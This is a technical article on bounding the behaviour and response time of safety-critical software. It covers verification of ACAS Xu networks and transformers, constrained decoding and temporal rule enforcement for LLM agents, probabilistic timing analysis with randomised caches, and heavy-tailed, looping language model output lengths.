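A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of 1,000 tokens. This number alone does not rule out a proof. The five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, stored as 32-bit numbers, have up to 2¹⁶⁰ (about 10⁴⁸) combinations, and Reluplex did not check them individually. A few inequalities described the whole input region, and one linear program could cover all the inputs that put the network's units in the same states.

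Five ranges of numbers define a head-on encounter for ACAS Xu, but a language model's inputs can't be specified this way. For example, nobody can write down the set of all prompts in which an operator reports a leak, because it would include every wording and spelling mistake, combined with anything the agent's tools might have returned so far.

Sampling creates a different difficulty because the formula that turns scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero. Plain sampling can therefore produce any of the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ answers, including the dangerous ones, so a claim that the model never produces a dangerous answer is false. Some software discards unlikely tokens before the draw, but this does not show which complete answers remain possible.

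One could instead try to bound the probability of a dangerous answer. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies probabilistic model checking, a technique for calculating how likely a random process is to reach a given state. An exact calculation has to follow every possible continuation of the text. Even with only three candidate tokens at each step, a 20-token answer has 3²⁰ possible continuations, about 3.5 billion, and the calculation has to be repeated for each new prompt.

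Even with unlimited computing power, a proof that an agent's text answers are safe would require a definition of a dangerous answer. For ACAS Xu, the condition compares one score with four others. No such comparison works for text, because the same command can be safe in one state of the plant and dangerous in another. A second model could classify the answers as safe or unsafe, but the proof would then show only how that model classifies them.

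### What researchers have proved about transformers

Language models are transformers, which are harder to verify than the ACAS Xu networks. A transformer's attention layers determine how much each token influences the others. These layers multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, so fixing the state of every unit no longer makes the formulas linear.

Verifiers enclose each product between flat surfaces. If q and k both lie between 0 and 1, their product never exceeds either number, so either can serve as a flat upper surface. For q = 1 and k = 0.2, q gives a limit of 1, while k gives the true value, 0.2. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) combine the two limits by taking the smaller of q and k. This equals q − ReLU(q − k), so they can reuse techniques developed for ordinary networks.

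Liu and colleagues tested the method on ten models that classify the sentiment of a sentence, including TinyBERT, a compressed language model. The property was robustness, meaning that the classification stays the same if the numbers that represent selected words change by less than a set amount. The method was more precise than the best earlier one on most of the 1,400 tasks. The models assign labels rather than generate text, and each proof covers small changes to one sentence. They describe transformer verification as being at a very early stage.

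*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends certificates towards the scale of GPT-2, a 2019 model whose smallest version has about 124 million parameters. It certifies findings about the model's internal parts, such as that one position keeps the highest attention score across a set of similar inputs. These certificates don't bound the harm a model's output can do, though they may help researchers understand the model.

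In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) conclude that directly verifying large models poses severe problems of scale and specification. They recommend placing the model behind a narrow interface and focusing proofs on the parts around it.

### Restricting what the model can output

Constrained decoding is one way to build such an interface. Before each draw, the software works out the set A of tokens that a grammar or fixed list of actions allows next. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest:

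pᵢ′ = pᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼ, summed over the tokens j in A.

When software restricts a model's output to a grammar, the model cannot produce a forbidden output, whatever the prompt or its weights. An agent that chooses from 20 fixed actions has 20¹⁰ (about 10¹³) possible ten-step sequences, and engineers can review each of the 20 actions in advance. The proof concerns the grammar and the software that applies it, which are ordinary programs.

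A grammar can ensure that each tool call is well formed, but many safety rules depend on what happened earlier. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which enforces such rules. Developers write them in a small language with terms such as Before, After and Forall. For example, a shop's customer-service agent must identify the customer before it looks up an order, and the order must belong to that customer.

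Agent-C records all tool calls and their results. Before a new call runs, Agent-C adds it to the record, translates the record and the rules into logical formulas, and uses a solver to check whether they are consistent. If the call breaks a rule, Agent-C discards it and has the model generate another. It can go back to an earlier point in the call with open-weight models, but it has to resend the whole prompt to models behind a commercial interface. After a set number of failed attempts, it records an error instead of making the call.

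Kamath and colleagues tested the system on simulated retail and airline customer service. Conformance to the rules rose from 77.4 to 100 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 percent for GPT-5. The design should produce 100 percent because the software blocks every call that breaks a rule. The result confirms that the implementation worked, but the score would not fall if the developers had forgotten a rule. The share of tasks completed within the rules also rose, from 71.8 to 75.2 percent for Claude and from 66.1 to 70.6 percent for GPT-5. Both agents failed the remaining tasks without breaking any rule.

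Agent-C can block a call but cannot make the model issue one, which matters in a control loop. Developers can write a rule that the agent must close a file after opening it, but if the model ends the session without closing the file, Agent-C can only report an error. A shop can tolerate that error, or a delay while the model tries again, but a reactor that needs cooling within two seconds cannot. The time for the retries and the solver would also need a bound.

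An agent can also take a permitted action at the wrong time. Suppose a rule allows an agent to add a reagent only after it has started cooling the reactor. The agent could follow this rule and still cause an accident by adding the reagent one second after it starts the cooling, while the reactor is still too hot. Agent-C's rules can refer to current readings, so developers could add a temperature limit, but they would first need to know which temperatures are safe.

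The ACAS Xu networks can issue only five advisories, all of them permitted, yet Bak and Tran found a case in which one advisory turned the aircraft back into the intruder's path. They could find it because a few numbers describe an encounter and simple equations predict how it continues. An agent with the same five actions but free text as input would have no comparable set of situations to check.

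## Estimated time bounds on processors with randomised caches

Two European research projects, PROARTIS and its successor PROXIMA, tried to get time bounds for complex processors by deliberately randomising the behaviour of their caches. Engineers could then run a program a few hundred times and estimate the probability that it would exceed a given time. PROXIMA ran from October 2013 to September 2016 with a budget of €6.8 million (Cazorla, 2016, *Improving measurement-based timing analysis through randomisation and probabilistic Analysis*).

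Such an analysis produces a probabilistic WCET (pWCET). For a braking routine, the pWCET might give a probability of at most 10⁻⁶ that a run exceeds 400 microseconds, and at most 10⁻¹² that it exceeds 450 microseconds. Engineers decide which exceedance probability the system can tolerate and use the corresponding time as the budget.

### Why anyone would make a cache random

A cache consists of many sets, each with room for a few items. In a conventional cache, an item's address determines its set. When a set is full, a common rule called LRU evicts the least recently used item to make room for a new one. If a program alternates between two items that share a set with room for only one, each access evicts the other item, so every access is a miss. Whether the two items share a set depends on their addresses, which can change whenever engineers rebuild the software. Bernat and Cazorla warn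 that slight changes in memory layout can cause large and systematic increases in misses, which are difficult to predict or test for.

Testing on a conventional cache can miss this problem completely. A thousand runs with the same favourable layout give no information about an unfavourable one. The share of slow runs in a test depends on which layouts and starting states the engineers chose, so it can't be treated as the probability of a slow run.

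With random placement, the hardware randomly assigns items to cache sets again for each run. With random replacement, it also picks at random which item to remove. Each possible cache behaviour is then as likely in a test run as in service.

### An Airbus application on a simulated processor

In *Measurement-Based Probabilistic Timing Analysis*, Wartel, Kosmidis and colleagues (2013) tried the method on an Airbus application that collects data for the flight control computers. The application normally runs on the MPC755, the processor for which Airbus had obtained computed bounds for other programs. Wartel and colleagues considered static analysis impractical here, mainly because of how the caches write data back to memory and how much operating-system code runs alongside the application.

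The MPC755 lacks the random caches that the method needs, so the team used a simulator. The simulated processor had two levels of cache with random placement and replacement, and executed instructions in program order to prevent timing anomalies. The team analysed four programs, which read incoming messages, unpack them, process the data and switch between applications.

The experiment began with 100 runs of each program and added 50 at a time, with two statistical tests after each addition. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks that the distribution of execution times does not change over time, by measuring the largest gap between the distributions of two groups of runs. The runs test checks for independence. One version marks each run as above or below the median time and counts the unbroken stretches of equal marks. If slow runs cluster together, there are fewer stretches than expected by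 chance.

Each test yields a p-value, the probability of a result at least as irregular as the one observed if the assumption is true. For independence, the p-values were 0.85, 0.08, 0.68 and 0.07. All four programs passed, but two passed only narrowly if the cut-off was the usual 0.05. Passing does not prove independence, because a few hundred runs may not reveal a weak dependence. The simulated hardware gives a stronger reason to assume independence, since it makes a fresh random draw for each run, but engineers using ordinary hardware would have only the test.

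### Fitting the tail

A few hundred runs cannot directly reveal an event that occurs once in 10¹⁵ runs. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and tails, offers a way to extrapolate. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large block of independent runs approximately follows a distribution of the form

F(x) = exp(−(1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ)),

regardless of the exact distribution of the individual runs. Here μ sets the location of the curve, σ its spread and ξ its shape. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes the Gumbel distribution, exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/σ)).

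Wartel and colleagues divided the runs into blocks of 50 and kept the maximum of each block. They used a further test to check that a Gumbel distribution was suitable, fitted one, and stopped adding runs once another 50 barely changed the curve. This took 600 runs for one program and 250 or 300 for the others. If the blocks do not overlap, 250 runs give only five maxima, which is very little data for fitting a curve that the team extended to a probability of 10⁻¹⁶.

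The alternative to block maxima is to keep every run that exceeds a high threshold u. The amount y by which these runs exceed it approximately follows the generalised Pareto distribution:

P(X > u + y, given X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), or exp(−y/σ) when ξ = 0.

Multiplying by the share of runs above u gives the exceedance probability for any run. This σ is generally not the same number as in the formula for maxima, but ξ has the same meaning in both:

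- If ξ is negative, the tail ends at u + σ/|ξ|, and no run can take longer.
- If ξ is zero, the tail has no end but falls exponentially. Making an overrun ten times rarer always costs the same amount of extra time.
- If ξ is positive, the tail falls much more slowly, as a power of the time. Each further factor of ten costs more than the last.

Suppose 5 percent of runs take more than 500 microseconds and σ is 10 microseconds. The shape then has the following effect:

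| Shape ξ | Time exceeded once in 1,000 runs | Time exceeded once in a billion runs | Longest possible time |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 527 µs | 549 µs | 550 µs |
| 0 | 539 µs | 677 µs | No limit |
| 0.2 | 559 µs | 2,183 µs | No limit |

The three tails are only 32 microseconds apart at a probability of one in 1,000, which a test can reach, but more than 1,600 microseconds apart at one in a billion. A small error in the estimated shape can therefore make the bound badly wrong. Wartel and colleagues avoided estimating the shape by choosing the Gumbel distribution, for which ξ is zero. This choice usually errs on the safe side if the true shape is negative, but can make the bound far too low if it is positive.

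### The bounds for the four programs

Wartel and colleagues derived the exceedance probability they needed from the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. A task that runs 100 times a second runs 360,000 times an hour, which leaves

10⁻⁹ ÷ 360,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per run.

They therefore considered 10⁻¹⁵ sufficient and also calculated bounds at 10⁻¹⁶. For comparison, they measured the same programs on the simulator with a conventional cache. All times are in processor cycles.

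| Program | Longest run, conventional cache | Estimated bound at 10⁻¹⁶, random cache | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read messages | 2,731,095 | 2,735,109 | 0.1% |
| Unpack messages | 1,289,408 | 1,294,519 | 0.4% |
| Process data | 1,416,794 | 1,470,490 | 3.8% |
| Switch applications | 1,107,376 | 1,124,934 | 1.6% |

Companies that rely on measurement usually take the longest observed run and add a margin of about 20 percent. The estimated bounds are 14 to 17 percent lower than the figures with this margin added. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean (2019), in *A Survey of Probabilistic Timing Analysis Techniques for Real-Time Systems*, point out that a 20 percent margin is not guaranteed to be enough.

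Each program took less than five minutes to measure and analyse, and the random cache slowed the average run by less than 1 percent. Lowering the exceedance probability from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹³ raised the bounds by at most 0.81 percent, but this small increase depends on the assumption that ξ is zero.

The case study does not establish that the bounds are safe, because nobody knew the programs' true worst case and there was no computed bound to compare with. Later studies went beyond this simulator. Baldovin, Mezzetti and Vardanega (2015), in *Timing Analysis of an Avionics Case Study on Complex Hardware/Software Platforms*, applied the method to a real avionics system, with randomisation in software on a single core and in hardware on a multicore processor. Fernandez, Morales and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Timing Analysis on Time-Randomized Platforms for the Space Domain*, used a real platform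 modified for the purpose.

### A slow case that testing almost never finds

Reineke (2014), in *Randomized Caches Considered Harmful in Hard Real-Time Systems*, objected that a few hundred runs can miss a slow case that is still far too common. Suppose a loop alternates between two items, a and b, and each cache set has room for only one. The hardware randomly assigns each item to a set at the start and keeps that placement for the whole run. With s sets, a and b share a set with probability 1/s, in which case every access is a miss, whereas only the first two accesses are misses if the items are in different sets.

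With a million sets, the probability of seeing the slow case at least once in 10,000 test runs is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000 ≈ 1%.

If a control loop is slow once in a million runs, the chance of seeing a slow run in 300 tests is 0.03 percent. The tests would almost certainly give the same results as for a loop that can never be slow, so the method would calculate the same bound for both. A low bound would be wrong for the first loop, and a high bound would be too loose to be useful for the second.

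Reineke concedes that a million sets is unrealistic, but similar cases arise in ordinary caches. For example, if a loop uses four items and the cache has 100 sets of three places each, the probability that all four items land in the same set, which can hold only three, is (1/100)³, again one in a million.

In *Randomized Caches Can Be Pretty Useful to Hard Real-Time Systems* (2015), Mezzetti, Ziccardi and colleagues, including PROXIMA's coordinator, Cazorla, replied to Reineke. They accept that the objection was valid against the original method, but argue that a newer technique called Heart of Gold answers it. In this technique, engineers analyse the random parts of the hardware to calculate how likely a slow case is. They then add test runs, or make the slow case more likely during testing, until the probability of missing it is below the tolerated limit.

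For an event with a probability of one in a million and a limit of 10⁻⁹, the number of runs n must satisfy

(1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ ≤ 10⁻⁹,

which requires about 21 million runs. Making the event more frequent is probably the more practical option. The technique solves Reineke's problem only for events that engineers have identified by studying the hardware and the program's memory accesses. Wartel and colleagues had promoted the original method partly because it needed virtually no such knowledge.

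### Random or predictable replacement

Reineke also argued that measurement does not need random replacement. Early versions of the method started each run with an empty cache and kept input-dependent accesses out of it. Under those conditions, an LRU cache has the same hits and misses every time the program follows a given path. One measurement per path is then enough to find the worst cache behaviour, while a random cache needs hundreds.

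Mezzetti and colleagues answered that the single measurement is valid only for one memory layout. If engineers rebuild the software and the addresses move, they have to measure again. Random placement covers the possible layouts in one set of tests.

The two sides also disagreed about which cache is better for static analysis. Reineke considered a set with eight places and an item reused after seven other accesses. With LRU, the item is certain to still be in the cache. With random replacement, an analysis can guarantee only a probability of (7/8)⁷, or 39 percent. Mezzetti and colleagues countered with a program that cycles through five items in a cache with four places. LRU always removes the item that will be used next, so every access misses. With random replacement, four of the five accesses in the second cycle each have a guaranteed hit probability of at least (3/4)⁴, or 32 percent.

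Both examples are correct, but neither settles which cache is better in general. Randomisation has a clearer advantage in robustness, which Reineke also considers possible. An unlucky memory layout on a conventional cache slows every run on every aircraft that carries the software, whereas random placement makes the same clash rare. However, a processor that chooses the placement only at startup would keep a bad one until the next restart. Any single run would still have a low probability of being slow, but the slow runs would come one after another.

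### Program B

Dependence between runs matters because a processor usually runs several tasks. To check whether a low-priority task will finish in time, engineers add up the times of all the runs that can delay it. If the times are independent, engineers can calculate the distribution of the total by convolution, which works out the probability of every combination of times and adds up the probabilities of combinations with the same total.

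Real running times are seldom independent, and the usual definition of pWCET does not justify treating them as if they were. Bozhko, Marković and colleagues show this in *What Really is pWCET?*, using an example from Davis and Cucu-Grosjean. Engineers had hoped that a pWCET would let them assume independence because it is an upper bound.

Program B cycles through four paths, one per run, which take 10, 20, 30 and 40 units of time, each plus or minus 2. Nobody knows which path comes first, so any single run is equally likely to take any of the four. The usual definition therefore gives a pWCET of 12, 22, 32 or 42 units, each with a probability of 0.25. This bound is valid for a single run.

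Now let Program B run every 50 units and take priority over a second task, which needs 110 units and has a deadline at 200. By then Program B has run four times, once on each path. Even if every run is as fast as possible, the total is

10 + 20 + 30 + 40 − 4 × 2 = 92 units.

Together with the second task's 110 units this makes 202, so the second task is certain to miss its deadline.

Convolution treats the four runs as independent draws from the pWCET, so it includes impossible combinations, such as four runs of 12 units. The second task meets its deadline if the four draws total at most 90, which happens in 66 of the 256 equally likely combinations. The analysis therefore gives about a 0.26 chance of meeting a deadline that the task always misses. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean had warned of this problem in the text around their definition, but the definition alone does not exclude it.

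### A definition that permits convolution

Bozhko and colleagues propose a stronger definition. Take all the ways in which the system could behave, and divide them into groups. A distribution F is a valid pWCET for a task if, for each run of the task and each possible pattern of arrival times, some division meets two conditions:

1. Within each group, the time of this run is independent of the times of all other runs.
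2. Within each group, the probability that the run takes longer than x is at most 1 − F(x), for every x.

For Program B, Bozhko and colleagues group the possible behaviours by the path that comes first. That path determines the path of every later run, so only the small variation of 2 units remains. Assuming this variation is independent, the first condition holds. But for any given run there is one group in which it takes the slowest path, so F has to cover a time of 40 plus or minus 2 with certainty. The corrected bound leads to the right conclusion, that the second task will miss its deadline, but it is no better than the ordinary worst case. They accept that a pWCET offers little benefit when a program's behaviour is mostly deterministic.

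They proved that this definition is strong enough to justify a simplified model in which the time of every run is an independent draw from its task's pWCET. For any task and time limit, the probability of finishing late is no higher in the real system than in the model. They checked the proof with Coq, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument.

The theorem requires a scheduler under which a longer run never lets another run finish earlier, and some schedulers violate this condition. In one of the paper's examples, the first task takes 3 or 4 time units with equal probability, and no task can interrupt another. If the first task takes 3 units, a long low-priority task starts just before an urgent one arrives, and the urgent task misses its deadline. If it takes 4, the urgent task runs before the low-priority one and finishes in time. The true probability of a miss is therefore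 0.5, but replacing the first task's time with a supposedly safe bound of 4 or 5 units lowers the calculated probability to zero.

Engineers can use the definition without listing every possible behaviour. Bozhko and colleagues cite an autonomous-vehicle application whose running times depended on each other. Other researchers had described these times with a hidden Markov model, in which the system moves between a few unobserved states and the times are independent once the state is known. The states can serve as the groups, and the worst of their distributions at each point gives the pWCET. The paper leaves open which existing methods for estimating a pWCET satisfy the new definition, and how many observations it would take to check one.

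### Whether the tests resemble service

Suppose a program usually takes about half a millisecond but needs a full millisecond after a sensor fails, and the sensor works throughout the tests. The test runs may be independent and identically distributed, and the tail fitted to their times may give a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ that a run exceeds 0.6 milliseconds. In service, the actual probability is at least the probability that a run follows a sensor failure, which could be many orders of magnitude higher.

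Davis and Cucu-Grosjean call the missing condition representativeness: the inputs and hardware states in the tests must represent those that will occur in operation. They consider this the main challenge for measurement-based methods, and add that a single sample may not be able to represent every way people will use the system. No calculation on the test runs can establish representativeness, because the runs contain no information about situations the testers left out.

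Random caches solve only the cache's part of the problem, and testers must still choose the inputs. In the Airbus case study, the data-processing program can take several paths, and its bound covers only the paths that the tests exercised. Industry experts judged that coverage sufficient, so the bound at 10⁻¹⁶ rested partly on a judgment to which nobody had assigned a probability.

A language model that draws its tokens at random is similar to a processor with a randomised cache. Engineers can run the model repeatedly on one prompt and get independent answers if each run starts from the same state. The results describe only that prompt, and extending them to future prompts requires a sample that represents what operators, sensors and tools will send to the model. The same requirement applies when researchers fit tail distributions to the length of answers or to how often models misbehave.

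### Two perception systems from 2026

Two recent projects first limit how much work a program can do, then measure how long it takes. *Physics-Bounded mmWave Sensing for Schedulable, Privacy-Preserving Human Pose Estimation* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) presents PRISM, which uses radar to estimate the positions of people's joints. One intended use is detecting falls in bathrooms, where cameras would be too intrusive.

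A person fills only a small part of the radar's field and moves at a limited range of speeds. PRISM therefore processes a restricted region, handles at most a set number of people, and makes a fixed number of calculations for each person. It has several operating profiles that trade accuracy for speed. For each radar frame, it selects the most accurate profile whose worst-case time fits the deadline.

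Zheng and colleagues obtain their time bound by counting the operations that each profile can require and combining the counts with operation times measured in deliberately unfavourable tests. They describe this approach as consistent with measurement-based probabilistic analysis, but they do not extrapolate the bound from observed runs. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a small low-cost computer, PRISM missed no deadlines on recordings from four public datasets.

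The counts are the most reliable part of this bound. The time measurements have the same weakness as Airbus's old method of adding up measured times. Zheng and colleagues also assume a single thread, a fixed processor frequency and no interference from other programs. They acknowledge that competing programs may require a larger margin.

Takano (2026), in *Conditional Work Bounds and Timing Evidence for an Industrial NDT Scan Matcher*, is more cautious. The program in question belongs to Autoware, a software system for autonomous driving. It works out where a vehicle is by matching each laser scan to a map, and has 100 milliseconds before the next scan arrives. Takano rewrote its core in the Rust programming language with strict limits: at most 31 passes over the scan, 2,000 points per pass and 64 nearby map cells per point. The number of basic calculations can therefore never exceed

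31 × 2,000 × 64 = 3,968,000.

Takano then built inputs that reach this limit or strain the program in other ways, and timed them. The longest run took 988 milliseconds in the original C++ version and 611 in the Rust version. The inputs were artificial, so a car on the road would not necessarily be that late. In recordings from actual driving, scans had at most 1,500 points, and no point had more than 10 nearby cells. But the limit on calculations does not guarantee an answer within 100 milliseconds. It also leaves out work such as memory allocation, which the C++ version performs about 11 times per point in each pass.

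For this reason Takano claims no certified time bound. The study fits generalised Pareto tails to the slowest 5 percent of runs in each session, but allows extrapolation only if the runs pass a check for independence and the curve fits the observed data well. The main results are the longest observed times.

The independence check is necessary because temperature, memory contents and background programs change slowly on an ordinary computer, so successive runs often resemble each other. If a thousand runs consist of 50 groups of 20 nearly identical ones, they contain about as much information about the tail as 50 independent runs. Passing the check would not make the inputs representative, because Takano designed them to be slow. A tail fitted to repeated runs on one input describes how much the computer's timing varies on that input, not how often a vehicle would encounter a similar scene.

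## Language models that do not stop generating

Tail fitting can fail badly as a way to bound the length of a language model's answers, and therefore the running time, even though the method seems suited to a model that draws its tokens at random. An experiment from November 2026 illustrates this.

### 45,000 answers to maths problems

Chen (2026), in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, gave 500 competition maths problems to three models and drew 30 answers per problem from each, or 45,000 in all. The models were Llama-3.3-70B, a general model, and NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano and Nemotron Super, reasoning models that write out long working before they answer. Each model ran alone on one GPU, with a temperature of 0.6 and an output cap of 65,536 tokens. Chen mainly wanted to know whether a combination of models solves more problems than the best single one, and analysed output lengths afterwards.

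| Model | Median length (tokens) | 99th percentile | Answers at the cap, of 15,000 | Of these, ending in exact repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 463 | 2,039 | 6 | 3 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | 1,890 | 18,096 | 9 | 8 |
| Nemotron Super 49B v1.5 | 2,249 | 22,804 | 16 | 14 |

Only 31 answers reached the cap. In 25 of them, the last 4,096 tokens were one passage repeated, and in four of those 25 the passage was a single token.

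The last 11 of Llama-3.3-70B's 15,000 requests took almost 40 minutes, or 54 percent of the whole run, while the first 14,989 took 31 minutes. Chen had also planned to test a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. It completed 4,354 requests in twelve minutes but then slowed to about 1.2 a minute, and Chen abandoned the run after three hours with less than a third of the answers done. Runaway answers probably caused the slowdown, since two of the eight answers in a preliminary test had reached the cap, but Chen did not inspect the answers from the main run.

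### Extrapolating from the ordinary answers

Suppose an engineer knows only the median and the 99th percentile for Llama-3.3-70B, and wants to estimate how often an answer will reach 65,536 tokens. An exponential tail has the form P(L > n) = A·exp(−n/τ), where L is the length of the answer. It has to fall from 0.5 at 463 tokens to 0.01 at 2,039, which gives

τ = (2,039 − 463) / ln 50 ≈ 403 tokens

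P(L > 65,536) ≈ 0.01 × exp(−(65,536 − 2,039) / 403) ≈ 10⁻⁷⁰.

A power law, P(L > n) = A·n^(−α), falls much more slowly. Through the same two points it gives

α = ln 50 / ln(2,039 / 463) ≈ 2.64

P(L > 65,536) ≈ 0.01 × (65,536 / 2,039)^(−2.64) ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The observed rate was 6 in 15,000, or 4 × 10⁻⁴. The exponential prediction is wrong by 66 orders of magnitude, and even the power law is too low by a factor of almost 400. The same calculation gives quite different results for the two reasoning models:

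| Model | Exponential prediction | Power-law prediction | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10⁻⁷⁰ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Nemotron Nano | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Nemotron Super | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.7 × 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |

For the Nemotron models the power law is slightly too high, which errs on the safe side. The cap is only three or four times their 99th percentile, compared with 32 times for Llama, so the extrapolation is much shorter. But an engineer with only the two percentiles can't tell whether the power law will be roughly right or far too low.

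The sample also pools 500 problems, so its percentiles do not describe any single prompt. If all six of Llama's capped answers came from one problem, Llama would have reached the cap in 20 percent of its attempts at that problem, and might never reach it on the other 499. An agent in a control loop would receive a different mix of prompts.

Repetition is also a separate failure mode. The length of an ordinary answer depends on how much working the problem needs, but a model that has started repeating itself may never stop. We can therefore learn little from the 14,994 answers that Llama finished about how often it gets stuck, although a few did repeat for a while before ending. Reineke objected similarly to randomised caches, arguing that a few hundred fast runs do not reveal a rare placement that makes the program slow.

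### How a model gets stuck

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, counted an answer as looping if the same short passage appeared at least 20 times. Every open reasoning model they tested looped at low temperatures. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model that learned to imitate the answers of the larger QwQ-32B, looped in 30 percent of its answers, compared with 4 percent for QwQ-32B. Most models also looped more on harder problems. At temperature zero, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51 percent of its answers to the hardest problems and 13 percent of its answers to the easiest.

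Models may repeat themselves without stopping partly because they cannot tell which step comes next. Suppose that in the training data the correct next step follows 70 percent of the time, and a restatement of an earlier fact follows 30 percent of the time. If the model can't distinguish the correct step from four others, it spreads the 70 percent evenly over all five, giving each 14 percent. Restating the fact is now the most probable option. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the model restates the fact, ends up in nearly the same position and restates it again. Each repetition also makes the next one more probable.

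Pipis and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism in small transformers trained on an artificial task and found similar patterns in a few answers from a real model. Raising the temperature helps a model break out of a loop, but they consider this a stopgap because the model still has not learned the right step. Chen's models got stuck at a temperature of 0.6.

Setting a reasoning model's temperature to zero makes endless repetition more likely. Engineers may be tempted to do so because they want the same output for the same input. This makes the system more deterministic, but it does not make its running time easier to bound.

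### Why ordinary lengths have heavy tails

Answers that end normally also vary more in length than they would under an exponential distribution. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) reports on 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with 100 answers to each. On average, the 99th-percentile length for a prompt was 10.8 times the median, compared with 6.6 times for an exponential distribution. The longest tenth of the answers accounted for 36 percent of the total length.

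The paper also contains a theorem that explains such tails. If every token had the same probability p of being the end marker, the chance of exceeding n tokens would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which is exponential. The theorem instead lets p differ from one answer to the next. An early random choice may commit the model to a brief reply or to a detailed explanation, and p is much lower for the explanation. The theorem assumes that p stays constant within an answer and that, close to zero, its density across answers behaves like c·p^(α−1), for some positive constants c and α. Averaging over all answers then gives

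P(L > n) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ f(p) dp ≈ c·Γ(α) / n^α for large n,

where f is the density of p and Γ(α) is a constant. This is a power law.

In the simplest case, every value of p is equally likely and the integral is exactly 1/(n + 1), so about one answer in 10,000 exceeds 10,000 tokens. If p were 0.01 in every answer, the chance of exceeding that length would be 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Almost all long answers come from the few cases in which p is very small.

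The assumption about p is plausible, but the paper supports it with examples rather than measurements. One example is JSON, a data format that requires every opened bracket to be closed, so a model writing it rarely stops midway. However, the probability of stopping jumps after the last bracket, so p is not constant within an answer.

The data do not confirm a power law either. An exponential curve passed a goodness-of-fit test for only 10.7 percent of the prompts. The best curve, in which the logarithm of the length follows Student's t distribution, passed for 93.1 percent, and its tail is even heavier than a power law's. The test was lenient because the curve's parameters were fitted to the same answers used in the test. Also, 100 answers per prompt are too few to measure events that occur once in 10,000 answers.

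Other measurements suggest that the tail of the length distribution depends on the task. In *Robust Length Prediction*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) sampled repeated answers to the same prompts, and in six examples the longest answer was two to four times the median length. In *Beyond Prediction*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a light tail for one set of reasoning problems and a heavier one for a mixture of tasks. Some of their reasoning prompts also caused models to loop until they reached the system's limit.

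### Whether an answer has to end

In theory, a transformer's answer always ends if the software samples from all tokens. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) proves that, after any text of any length, a transformer gives the end marker a probability of at least some fixed ε > 0. It follows that

P(L > n) ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ,

which shrinks to zero as n grows. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) reaches the same conclusion. The tail must therefore become exponential eventually, and the power law can hold only over a limited range.

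This result has little practical use because ε can be tiny. If ε were 10⁻⁹, the inequality would allow more than 99.99 percent of answers to exceed 65,536 tokens.

Most software also discards unlikely tokens before each draw. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, proved that this can remove the guarantee that an answer ends. They constructed a network that always ranks the end marker last. Its answers end with probability one when the software samples from all tokens, but never end if the software drops even the least likely token. As a remedy, they proposed keeping the end marker among the candidates at every step. This ensures that an answer eventually ends, but does not limit how long it can be.

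### A time bound from an output cap

An output cap provides that limit, regardless of why an answer is long. For an agent that may make up to K model calls, each followed by at most one tool call, the response time is at most

Σₖ (Pₖ + Nₖ·τₖ + sₖ), for k from 1 to K.

Here Pₖ is the longest time before the first token, including any wait for the server and the time the model takes to process the prompt (prefill). Nₖ is the output cap, τₖ the worst time per token and sₖ the time limit for the tool, which is zero if the agent calls none. Tool results also need a size limit, because each later call must process everything added so far.

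The time per token grows as an answer gets longer, because the model must read stored data about all the earlier tokens to generate each new one. In *SnowballCost*, Feng, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that for a model with 7 billion parameters, it rises from 5.7 milliseconds at the start of an answer to about 17 after a million tokens. On an otherwise idle server, the growth is negligible within a few hundred tokens. They measured 18.8 milliseconds per token for a model with 72 billion parameters.

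Suppose, then, that engineers have established the following worst cases:

- A small model needs 10 milliseconds before the first token and 6 per token.
- A large model needs 200 milliseconds before the first token and 20 per token.

Solving the formula for N gives the highest cap that meets each deadline:

| Deadline and permitted calls | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms, one model call | 6 tokens | Impossible |
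| 5 s, one model call | 831 tokens | 240 tokens |
| 5 s, three model calls and two tool calls of 500 ms | 220 tokens per call | 56 tokens per call |

For the large model with tools, for example, the calculation is

3 × 200 + 3 × 56 × 20 + 2 × 500 = 4,960 milliseconds.

Six tokens are enough for an action code but not for an explanation. The token limits for a five-second deadline are also tight for reasoning. Llama-3.3-70B's median answer in Chen's experiment had 463 tokens, so a cap of 240 would have cut off more than half of the answers. Commercial services set limits that are far too high to serve as bounds in a control loop. Feng and colleagues list a limit of 128,000 output tokens per request for GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Generating that many would take 43 minutes at 20 milliseconds per token.

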